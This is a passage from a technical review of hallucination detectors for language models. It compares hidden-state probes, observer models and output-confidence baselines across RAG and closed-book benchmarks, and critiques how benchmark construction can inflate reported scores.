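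*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) extends this approach from two scores to eighteen features and reports a higher AUROC than ReDeEP with each of seven analysing models. Neither experiment can show whether the model that wrote the answer relied on what it learned in training. Qwen's layers show how Qwen processes a finished answer alongside the documents, which may be enough to judge whether the answer agrees with them.

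## Trained detectors, and whether they read the documents

ReDeEP starts from a theory about which parts of a model use the documents. Other detectors are classifiers trained on hidden states from answers already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Some reach an AUROC of about 0.9, but nothing in the training forces the classifier to compare an answer with its documents. If unfaithful answers tend to be longer or worded differently, the classifier can learn to recognise length or wording instead.

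### From labelled answers to a detector

Many detectors are trained on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in which human annotators marked the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 responses by six models. Human labelling is slow, so other datasets use a language model to annotate responses.

With labels for individual words, a detector can score every token. With one label per answer, it has to combine the tokens first, usually by averaging their hidden states:

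h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ

where T is the number of answer tokens. Averaging can hide a small error, since one wrong name in a 50-token answer contributes only 2% of h̄. A token-level detector can use its highest token score as the score for the whole answer, which keeps the wrong name visible but also lets a single false alarm condemn a correct answer.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) measured how much the choice of tokens and layer matters, using RAGTruth and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In cross-validation on 5,000 answers, averaging over the answer's tokens gave an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.80, while the second-last token alone gave 0.63 to 0.70. A layer just past the middle (about layer 22 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) beat the last layer by 0.05 to 0.08. They tried only layers in the upper half of each model, so an earlier layer might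 do better.

The classifier can also memorise its training examples if it is not constrained enough. Logistic regression on all 5,120 numbers of each averaged Qwen2.5-14B state separated the 15,090 training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Reducing each state to 512 numbers with PCA raised the test score to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well, so the improvement came from constraining the classifier, not from PCA itself.

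### HalluRAG and RAGognizer

*The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) introduced early detectors of this kind. Several models answered questions using relevant or irrelevant Wikipedia passages, with instructions to admit when they didn't know. GPT-4o labelled each sentence, and Ridder and Schilling trained small neural networks to predict the labels from the models' internal states. The networks did much worse on a different dataset.

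*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) introduces RAGognize, a larger dataset with labels for individual tokens. Its questions concern facts whose sources are dated after 23 May 2024. The four Llama and Mistral models that answered them were trained too early to know these facts, so a correct answer had to come from the documents. In half of the 4,623 prompts, the researchers left out the passage with the answer and supplied only similar ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the 18,492 answers, and its labels had an F1 of 95.4% on the 100 answers that one person checked.

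RAGognizer trains the reader and the detector together. A small neural network takes the hidden state of each token after the middle layer (18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B) and predicts whether the token is unsupported. Training minimises

L = L_text + λ · L_detect

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_detect is the loss for labelling tokens as supported or unsupported, and λ is 1. The second term adjusts the reader's own layers as well as the detector, which pushes the hidden states of supported and unsupported tokens apart.

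In Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating the two kinds of token at the middle layer rose from 0.79 to 0.90. The share of answers containing unsupported content fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, compared with 43.8% after fine-tuning on reference answers alone. In Qwen3-4B, which made few such errors to begin with, the share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. The 0.79 result is the relevant one for judging whether an ordinary reader's layers show its errors, because the 0.90 comes from a model trained to make its errors detectable.

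The next table gives token-level AUROC on three question-answering datasets. An asterisk marks a detector trained on other answers from the same dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth (questions only) | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HallucinationProbes (a linear probe with light fine-tuning) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| LettuceDetect (a text classifier) | 0.96* | 0.61 | 0.69 |
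| RAGognizer | 0.90 | 0.93* | 0.77 |

RAGognizer reached 0.90 on RAGTruth without training on it, while LettuceDetect was excellent on RAGTruth but poor elsewhere. On whole answers, RAGognizer scored 0.87 on RAGTruth and 0.95 on RAGognize, compared with 0.68 and 0.61 for semantic entropy.

The perplexity row is a weak test of output confidence because it uses perplexity under Qwen3-4B, while other models wrote the answers in RAGTruth and RAGognize. An answer may have low perplexity under Qwen3-4B even if the model that wrote it assigned it low probability.

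### CORTEX and the effect of removing the documents

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, look for unsupported tokens by having an open-weight model process the same answer twice:

1. The model processes the question, the documents and the answer, then the question and the answer alone.
2. For each answer token i, the researchers subtract the second last-layer hidden state from the first. The difference Δhᵢ shows how much the documents changed the model's representation of that token.
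3. Some tokens depend on the documents only through earlier parts of the answer. To account for this, they compute cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, where the sum runs over earlier answer tokens and aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j.
4. A small neural network takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ and predicts whether the token is unsupported.
5. A smoothing step uses the fact that annotators mark runs of words. It assumes that two neighbouring tokens have the same label with a probability of 0.993, so isolated high scores shrink.

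For example, if the documents change a token's representation from (1, 0) to (3, 2), then Δh is (2, 2). If the token gives an attention weight of 0.5 to one earlier answer token whose own difference is (2, 0), that earlier token could explain (1, 0) of the change. Subtracting this from Δh gives c = (1, 2).

The table shows AUROC when Llama-3.1-8B processes the answers. RAGLens uses a separate network to break hidden states into simpler features and selects those that accompany unsupported text.

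| Detector | RAGTruth, tokens | HalluRAG, tokens | RAGTruth, answers | HalluRAG, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| RAGLens | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| CORTEX | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

CORTEX is best at locating unsupported tokens, but it has no clear advantage for whole answers. On HalluRAG, another detector had a higher answer-level AUROC with each of the three models that Furumai and colleagues tested. As with RAGognizer, the log-probabilities come from a model that didn't write the answers.

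Comparing the two passes also contributes less than the table suggests. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, Δh alone gave a token-level AUROC of 0.907, the same as RAGLens, which processes the answer only once. Adding c raised the AUROC to 0.916, and smoothing raised it to 0.937. More than half of CORTEX's lead over RAGLens in this case therefore comes from smoothing, which works with any token-level detector and doesn't depend on removing the documents.

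### Observer models

Rathmayr and colleagues designed CORTEX to detect unfaithful answers from the hidden states of a separate observer model rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer, a language model with fixed weights, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass without generating any text. Logistic regression on its averaged hidden states then gives the probability that the answer is unfaithful.

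They trained the probe on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses and tested it on 2,700 others, divided equally between questions, summaries and data-to-text.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck (a text-based fact checker) | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
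| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe combined with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probe outperformed the observer's own verdict by at least 0.166 across four observers. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the observer received one untested prompt and no examples. LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels, using only the text. The best probe's AUROC was 0.030 higher than LettuceDetect's, but its F1 was lower. Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone, so their errors partly differ.

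*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) probed a separate model in this way before Rathmayr and colleagues, who believed they were the first. Its linear probe on Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters gave robust results in the middle layers and beat the baselines by 5 to 27 points. Tan and colleagues also applied ReDeEP's scores to another model's answers in 2025.

The observer's size made little difference in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, which tested seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.825, higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.

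Observer models can detect errors in answers that another model wrote, without access to that model's internal representations. Detectors can therefore also check answers from closed models.

It also weakens the common interpretation that probes detect a trace of how an error arose. A probe on the answering model that detects an unfaithful answer after it is written may be using the same textual evidence as an observer model. To tell which signal the probe uses, researchers would have to compare the answering model's hidden states with an observer's on the same answers, which Rathmayr and colleagues did not do.

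An observer also can't give much warning before the answer exists. At the last token before the answer, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored only 0.52. Even a probe that only recognised data-to-text prompts should have scored higher, because those prompts are easy to recognise and lead to unfaithful responses most often. The reason may be that the 5,000 training answers came mainly from one task. In any case, each prompt in RAGTruth has responses from six models, some faithful and some not, so a probe that sees only the prompt could never fully separate them.

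### A linear probe against twelve alternatives

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found no benefit from using more elaborate classifiers on the hidden states. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on two sets of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. None of these is a test of retrieval-augmented question answering. The models processed right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets rather than generating their own.

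Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer for each model, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama, 16 of 32 in Mistral and 18 of 28 in Qwen. Lee and colleagues also built twelve more complex detectors to test particular ideas, such as tracking changes between layers, and none did better. They separately tested several published detectors, including the ICR Probe, which scored 0.578 but was designed for answers that a model generates itself.

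The paper's title refers to the difference between the average hidden state of wrong answers and that of right ones:

δ = μ(wrong) − μ(right)

Scoring each answer by its position along δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing δ from the hidden states reduced the AUROC to 0.499. A drop like this is close to guaranteed for a linear classifier, so it is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is a simple shift of the average. Suppose wrong answers average (4, 1) and right ones average (2, 1). Then δ, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0), and removing that direction leaves both groups with the same average. A linear classifier scores answers by a weighted sum of their coordinates, and any such sum now has the same average in both groups, so the classifier can barely separate them.

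A neural network with 256 hidden units stayed within 0.002 AUROC of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which is a better argument for simplicity. Averaging the probes from the best five layers raised the overall AUROC only to 0.954. Perplexity and entropy, which again measure how surprising the supplied text is rather than how confident a model was in its own answer, both scored about 0.53. Asking the model to judge the answer gave 0.66.

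The result depends heavily on using supplied answers. In a pilot test on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues applied the direction δ, derived from supplied answers, to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work, but it would need a different direction, since the directions for supplied and self-written answers were almost at right angles.

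### Taking the question and the documents away

Magata and Shimomura's *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether such detectors need the documents. They fed a model prepared answers under three conditions: the answer alone, the answer with the question, and the answer with both the question and the documents. In each condition, they measured how well internal features separated grounded answers from hallucinated ones. The features track how hidden states, and the next-token predictions computed from them, change through the model.

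Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. One can estimate it closely by going down the ranking from the riskiest answer to the safest, recording the share of answers so far that are hallucinated each time a hallucinated one appears, and averaging these shares. If two of ten answers are hallucinated and a detector ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AUPRC is about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of hallucinated answers, here 0.2, whereas the baseline for AUROC is always 0.5.

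On PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input reached an AUPRC of 0.97. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of that probe's gain over the baseline. If half of the answers were hallucinated, for instance, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only score would be 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47, or about 0.88. The answer-only probe would then be very good at recognising hallucinated answers without access to the financial reports.

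Magata and Shimomura use two controls to check whether a technical fault produced this result. One shuffles the labels, and the other replaces the natural answers with hashes, which are codes without ordinary wording. They conclude that the signal is in the answer's natural sequence of words, not in a simple leak of the labels.

The results also depend on how the wrong answers were produced. In a stress test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received each question, its documents and the right answer, and wrote a wrong answer of a specified type. A detector given only the answer separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as one given the full input. Using the answer alone worked much less well on TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people and no documents. Adding the question there gave a modest but consistent improvement.

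An answer-only signal can be useful. A model might recognise a false statement from its parametric knowledge, or natural errors might be vaguer than correct answers. But the signal would be useless outside the benchmark if it came only from wording typical of the model that wrote the wrong answers. An answer-only detector also can't change its score when the documents change. It would give "Jason Gerhardt" the same score whether the documents named him or Steve Burton.

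The answer alone is enough to reach 80.6% of the full probe's score, but the full probe may not get that much of its score from the answer's wording. It could get some of the same information by comparing the answer with the documents. The remaining 19.4% combines the contributions of the question and the documents, since the full input adds both.

### Artefacts of benchmark construction

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) makes a similar criticism on a larger scale. It compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B for all of them and eleven other models for a smaller set of tests. According to the paper, the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a right and a wrong answer. It therefore includes a control that measures only the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer, weighted toward rare words.

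The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which uses changes in the averaged hidden states between four layers from 60% to 85% of the model's depth.

| Dataset | Word comparison | Log-probability | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
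| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, the word comparison did better than almost every method that used hidden states. DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions instead of using the supplied ones. This is the paper's best evidence that supplied answers inflate results, because the questions and the method stayed the same.

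The word comparison is less convincing because it uses the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have. A high score shows that wrong answers differ from their right counterparts, but someone who saw only one answer might still be unable to tell whether it was right. Magata and Shimomura's answer-only condition is a better test of that.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that no method works on RAGTruth, which contradicts the results of Rathmayr, Ridder and Furumai and their colleagues. Their experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. They trained on 400 RAGTruth answers, while DRIFT has 49,164 input features for Llama-3.3-70B. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers and still needed to restrict the classifier to avoid memorisation. The figures in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text also conflict with those in their table. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57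 for all methods on RAGTruth, but the table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The text also describes the word comparison as close to chance on HaluBench, but the table lists it at 0.77.

### How far each detector's tests exclude an answer-only signal

Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the problem of deliberately wrong answers by using RAGTruth, whose answers are natural. But the observer's representations might indicate which model wrote an answer, which would help the probe because 9.3% of GPT-4's responses were unfaithful, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.894 overall, and averaged 0.857 within single models and 0.859 within single tasks. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.881. These controls rule out several shortcuts, but they don't show that the probe uses the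 documents. Showing that would require running the observer on the same 2,700 responses without the documents.

RAGognizer provides more direct evidence from a test on questions about well-known subjects. Its detector's AUROC for unfaithful answers was 0.94 when the documents contradicted what models had probably learned in training, 0.96 when they agreed with it, and 0.69 when there were no documents. A detector that relied on the answer's wording should not have scored so much lower without documents, although the task also changes when there is no text to be faithful to. If the same answers appeared in the first two settings with their labels reversed, a detector that ignored the documents could not have scored well on both.

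The results on RAGognize itself are easier to explain without assuming that the detector reads the documents. Half of the prompts are unanswerable and should be refused, and a detector can recognise a refusal from its wording. The unusual dates stop the four older models from knowing the answers, but Qwen3-4B is from 2025 and may have learned some of the facts.

CORTEX's subtraction should cancel much of what depends only on the answer, because the answer is the same in both passes. But documents can change the hidden states of names and common words differently, so Δh may still reveal which word it belongs to. Furumai and colleagues tested Δh with and without the later steps, but they didn't test a classifier trained only on the hidden states from the pass without documents. If that classifier also scored about 0.9, the documents would contribute little.

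The most important features in *Proxy Analyzers* measure how much attention the answer pays to the source text, which depends on the documents. But its eighteen features also include answer length, word overlap and the score of a separate text-based checker, so the result isn't due to hidden states alone. The researchers also cut source texts to 1,200 characters during training, so some supporting passages must have been missing. *HalluRAG*'s poor transfer is consistent with a signal that depends only on the answer, but it could equally reflect differences in the documents or the labels. *A Single Direction of Truth* showed that moving hidden states along its direction changed how often models hallucinated. This means the direction affects generation, but it doesn't establish what the probe uses when it processes a finished answer.

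Lee and colleagues give five pieces of evidence that their signal is not an artefact. In the first four, answer length gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, random labels gave chance results, the pattern appeared in all three models, and removing δ eliminated it. These results would also hold if the signal reflected only a difference in wording between right and wrong answers. The fifth is stronger evidence. Strengthening δ in Qwen2.5-7B made the model choose fewer truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and removing δ made it choose more. However, they did not test the answer without its question or source text.

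### New datasets and new models

A signal tied to one dataset's wording should disappear on another, and this often happens. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression on one RAGTruth task and tested it on the other two, keeping the annotators and model the same. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. A separate probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified data-to-text prompts perfectly, so a detector could easily learn to use the task type as a shortcut.

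Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers in different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. They suggest that each kind of hallucination has its own direction, but differences in wording between the datasets would produce the same result. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench.

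Rathmayr and colleagues' RAGTruth probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The high scores on questions are hard to interpret because HaluEval's wrong answers are artificial, and a cue such as length could work on both datasets. Length alone gave 0.71 on RAGTruth's questions.

*Proxy Analyzers* tested all seven observers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection not used in training. AUROC fell to 0.73–0.77, and balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below MiniCheck's. Between six and nine of the eighteen features reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a faithful answer. The researchers attribute much of this to the longer source texts.

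Detectors transfer more easily between the models that write the answers. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of training, the AUROC for its responses changed by no more than about 0.03, even when none of the test prompts had appeared in training. However, all six models date from 2023, and recent models make fewer and probably subtler errors. Even for these older models, the standard threshold can work poorly. Only about one in ten responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was unfaithful, and on these responses the Qwen2.5-14B probe ranked answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but its F1 at the standard threshold was only 0.40.

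## Hidden states compared with output confidence

Many evaluations compare trained detectors with token probabilities from a model that did not write the answer, which is a weak baseline. A fairer test uses the same model to write the answers and to supply both the hidden states and the output scores. Hidden states that rank errors less well than output scores could still be useful if they reveal errors that the scores miss, so it also matters how much a detector improves when it uses both.

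Most of these studies are closed-book. The main exception gives the model excerpts from company reports and compares several output scores with a probe at one fixed layer. It separately measures how the probe's AUROC changes with layer depth.

### Probes on the answer's own tokens

In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find the tokens that state the exact answer in each response, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last of these tokens.

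Two kinds of output score serve as baselines for the probe. One is the average or lowest score that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The other is P(True), for which the model is given the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Both were calculated over the whole response and again over the exact answer tokens alone. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, Math | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Llama-3-8B, Math |
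|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Best output score of any kind | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

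In this study, TriviaQA questions come without passages, Winobias questions are about which of two people a pronoun refers to, and Math consists of arithmetic problems. Two of the ten datasets include passages, and Orgad and colleagues report similar patterns across nearly all ten.

The probe on the exact answer token scores highest in every column, but some of the usual advantage of probes comes from choosing the right token. On TriviaQA with Mistral, taking the lowest token score over only the exact answer, instead of the whole response, raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. That 0.12 gain is larger than the probe's remaining lead of 0.10. For Llama, the probe's lead on TriviaQA is only 0.04.

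The gaps are widest on Winobias, perhaps simply because the trained probe learned to recognise sentences that go against a stereotype. Models often resolve the pronouns in this dataset by stereotype, so they make more errors on those sentences. This would explain why the probe scores 0.80 or more before the model has answered. The output scores were not trained, so they could not learn this pattern.

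Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different kinds of error. For questions where the model gave more than ten different answers, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, it was 0.59 to 0.67. The hidden states were therefore most informative about errors that repeated sampling would also reveal, and much less informative about consistent errors.

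When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely detected errors better than the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as closed-book recall of facts.

### Right answers that the model seldom writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model's hidden states contain but its output does not express. They collected up to 1,000 different answers to each of about 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. If the correct answer was missing, they added it. For each scoring method they then calculated

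K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers are right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Its answer probabilities rank the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, compared with five for P(True) and all eight for a linear probe on the hidden states.

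The output baselines were the answer's probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which was always the best of the three. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s, and the gain was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are relative, so if an output score ordered half the pairs correctly, a 40% gain would raise the share to 70%.

The comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 questions on the same four topics, while the output scores had no training. K compares answers to the same question, but a warning system usually has one answer per question and must identify which questions are risky, so a high K doesn't guarantee a high AUROC.

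The practical benefit was small. The models' normal answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. One reason for the small gain is that the samples often didn't include the right answer. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though it appeared in none of the 1,000 samples.

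### Predicting an error from the question

A detector that works before the model starts generating an answer could send difficult questions to a stronger model. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for closed-book questions. A small neural network takes the hidden states of the question's tokens at one intermediate layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A second version also uses the answer's tokens. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the name DRIFT for a different probe.

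Semantic entropy was the only output-based baseline. The question-only detector had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.007 to 0.167. The full detector, which also used the answer, had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 12. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, semantic entropy scored 0.785, the question-only detector 0.873 and the full detector 0.940.

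Beating semantic entropy with a single pass through the model is useful because semantic entropy requires generating several answers. But Bhatnagar and colleagues did not include token probability or P(True), which require much less compute. They also used the best layer for each combination, whereas output scores involve no choice of layer.

In the transfer tests, detectors given only the question and trained on one dataset mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on the others. This looks much better than Orgad and colleagues' result, but all four datasets test closed-book knowledge, and that kind of similarity also helped their probes. The transfer tests also included no output baseline.

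### The gain over a combined baseline

A hidden-state probe and an output confidence score can catch many of the same errors, so the probe may add little even if it catches more errors on its own. Suppose the output score catches eight of ten errors and the probe catches the same eight plus one more. Using both catches only one more error than using the output score alone.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this extra benefit directly by testing Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two closed-book cybersecurity tasks. In the open-recall task, the model receives the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and outputs its catalogue identifier. The other task is multiple choice.

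They first combined five blocks of information that require no access to hidden states:

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers that the model wrote | The letter that it chose |
| Surface form | Length, layout, and the number and position of identifiers | Length and word overlap of the options |
| Text content | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
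| Generation and sampling | Token scores, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Scores of the candidate letters, agreement between samples |
| Prompt context | The prompt and the type of task | The question and all its options |

This baseline is much broader than output confidence, which appears only in the fourth block. The method then has four steps:

1. A logistic regression for each block learns to predict errors and gives every answer a risk score.
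2. A second logistic regression learns how to weight the five scores. It trains on scores for answers that the first-level classifiers had not seen, so that it doesn't reward a block for memorising its examples.
3. The researchers repeat the second step with a sixth score, from a logistic regression on the hidden states.
4. They test both versions on the same new answers and calculate the gain.

In their notation, S* is the combined baseline, H is the hidden-state score, and

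Δ = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

| Model and task | Combined baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically significant. Hidden states look strongest on open recall when used alone, but adding them to output confidence helps least there. On multiple choice, a single layer scores higher than all five blocks combined.

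The small gains on open recall are weak evidence about hidden states in general, because the baseline was already close to the maximum score. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifiers in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.9826. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counts as correct. The same invented identifier can also appear in both the training and test answers, so a classifier can memorise it.

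The baselines differ, so one way to compare the gains is to divide each by the distance between its baseline and a perfect score. On open recall, the gain from hidden states is about 14% of that distance for both models. On multiple choice, it is about 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. The two tasks differ much less by this measure.

The gain from hidden states also depends on what the baseline contains. Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions usually include an explanation, which the original baseline left out. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.7689 and the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually returns only a letter, so its gain barely changed. Removing the generation and sampling block made hidden states look more valuable but made the final detector worse.

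A better probe did not help much on open recall. When the researchers turned each identifier into a statement about its existence and probed that statement, the AUROC of Qwen's hidden states rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

These experiments used hidden states from the answer tokens at a single layer, 70% of the way through each model. They therefore provide no evidence about early layers or about predicting errors before the model generates an answer.

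Other work has found gains of a similar size. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.915 for predicting whether a model's second answer would be right from a baseline of stated confidence, answer log-probability, a self-check and a sampling-based estimate. Adding a hidden-state probe raised the AUROC to 0.934. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared a probe with a detector that used only the text of a model's reasoning. The probe scored 0.81 for both model sizes, and the text detector scored 0.78 and 0.77.

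### A correctness direction that trails the output

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative result in closed-book tests of 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. Like Lee and colleagues, they scored answers along the direction between the average hidden states of wrong and right answers, but they estimated that direction from only 50 labelled questions.

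On three knowledge benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), this direction did worse than the best score based on the model's choice of option letter in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. Its AUROC was also lower than the output's in every model. More data helped, but a direction based on 200 questions still trailed by 8.2 to 12.8 points. A logistic regression probe did about as well as the simple direction, so the choice of classifier doesn't seem to explain the shortfall.

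The comparison also depends on the output score. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the direction beat cloze scoring, which uses the probability of an option's text instead of its letter. If cloze scoring had been the only baseline, hidden states would have appeared to contain more information than the output.

The exception was TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where the direction outperformed output confidence in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, although the advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B. But a direction calculated from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy, which means that much of the signal was in the answer text, as in Magata and Shimomura's audit. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether hidden states reveal that a model has misread its documents.

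These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. A score that is weaker than output confidence can still catch some errors that output confidence misses, and Armstrong and colleagues compared the two without combining them. The studies also differ in the number of labels. Li and colleagues had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions from one field, most of which were available for training in each round.

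### Difficult questions or a failing model

A probe that predicts an error from the question may only be detecting questions that most models get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states, so its baseline was not output confidence. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own do, the signal is probably about the question.

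The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of maths problems and three factual datasets, including HotpotQA without its documents. Across all questions, only Gemma's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than the best outside model did, by about 0.02 AUROC on the factual datasets. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's errors were a good guide to another's.

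The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now did better in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034, but not on maths. This is evidence of a faint private signal. The percentages reported with these differences imply that the probes' AUROC on such questions, averaged over layers, was only about 0.50 to 0.57.

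*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that in reasoning models, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared closed-book probes with features of the prompt, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 questions, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state before the first answer token predicted whether the model's answers were correct with accuracy only 2.4 percentage points higher than the best prompt baseline, which was within the variation between test folds.

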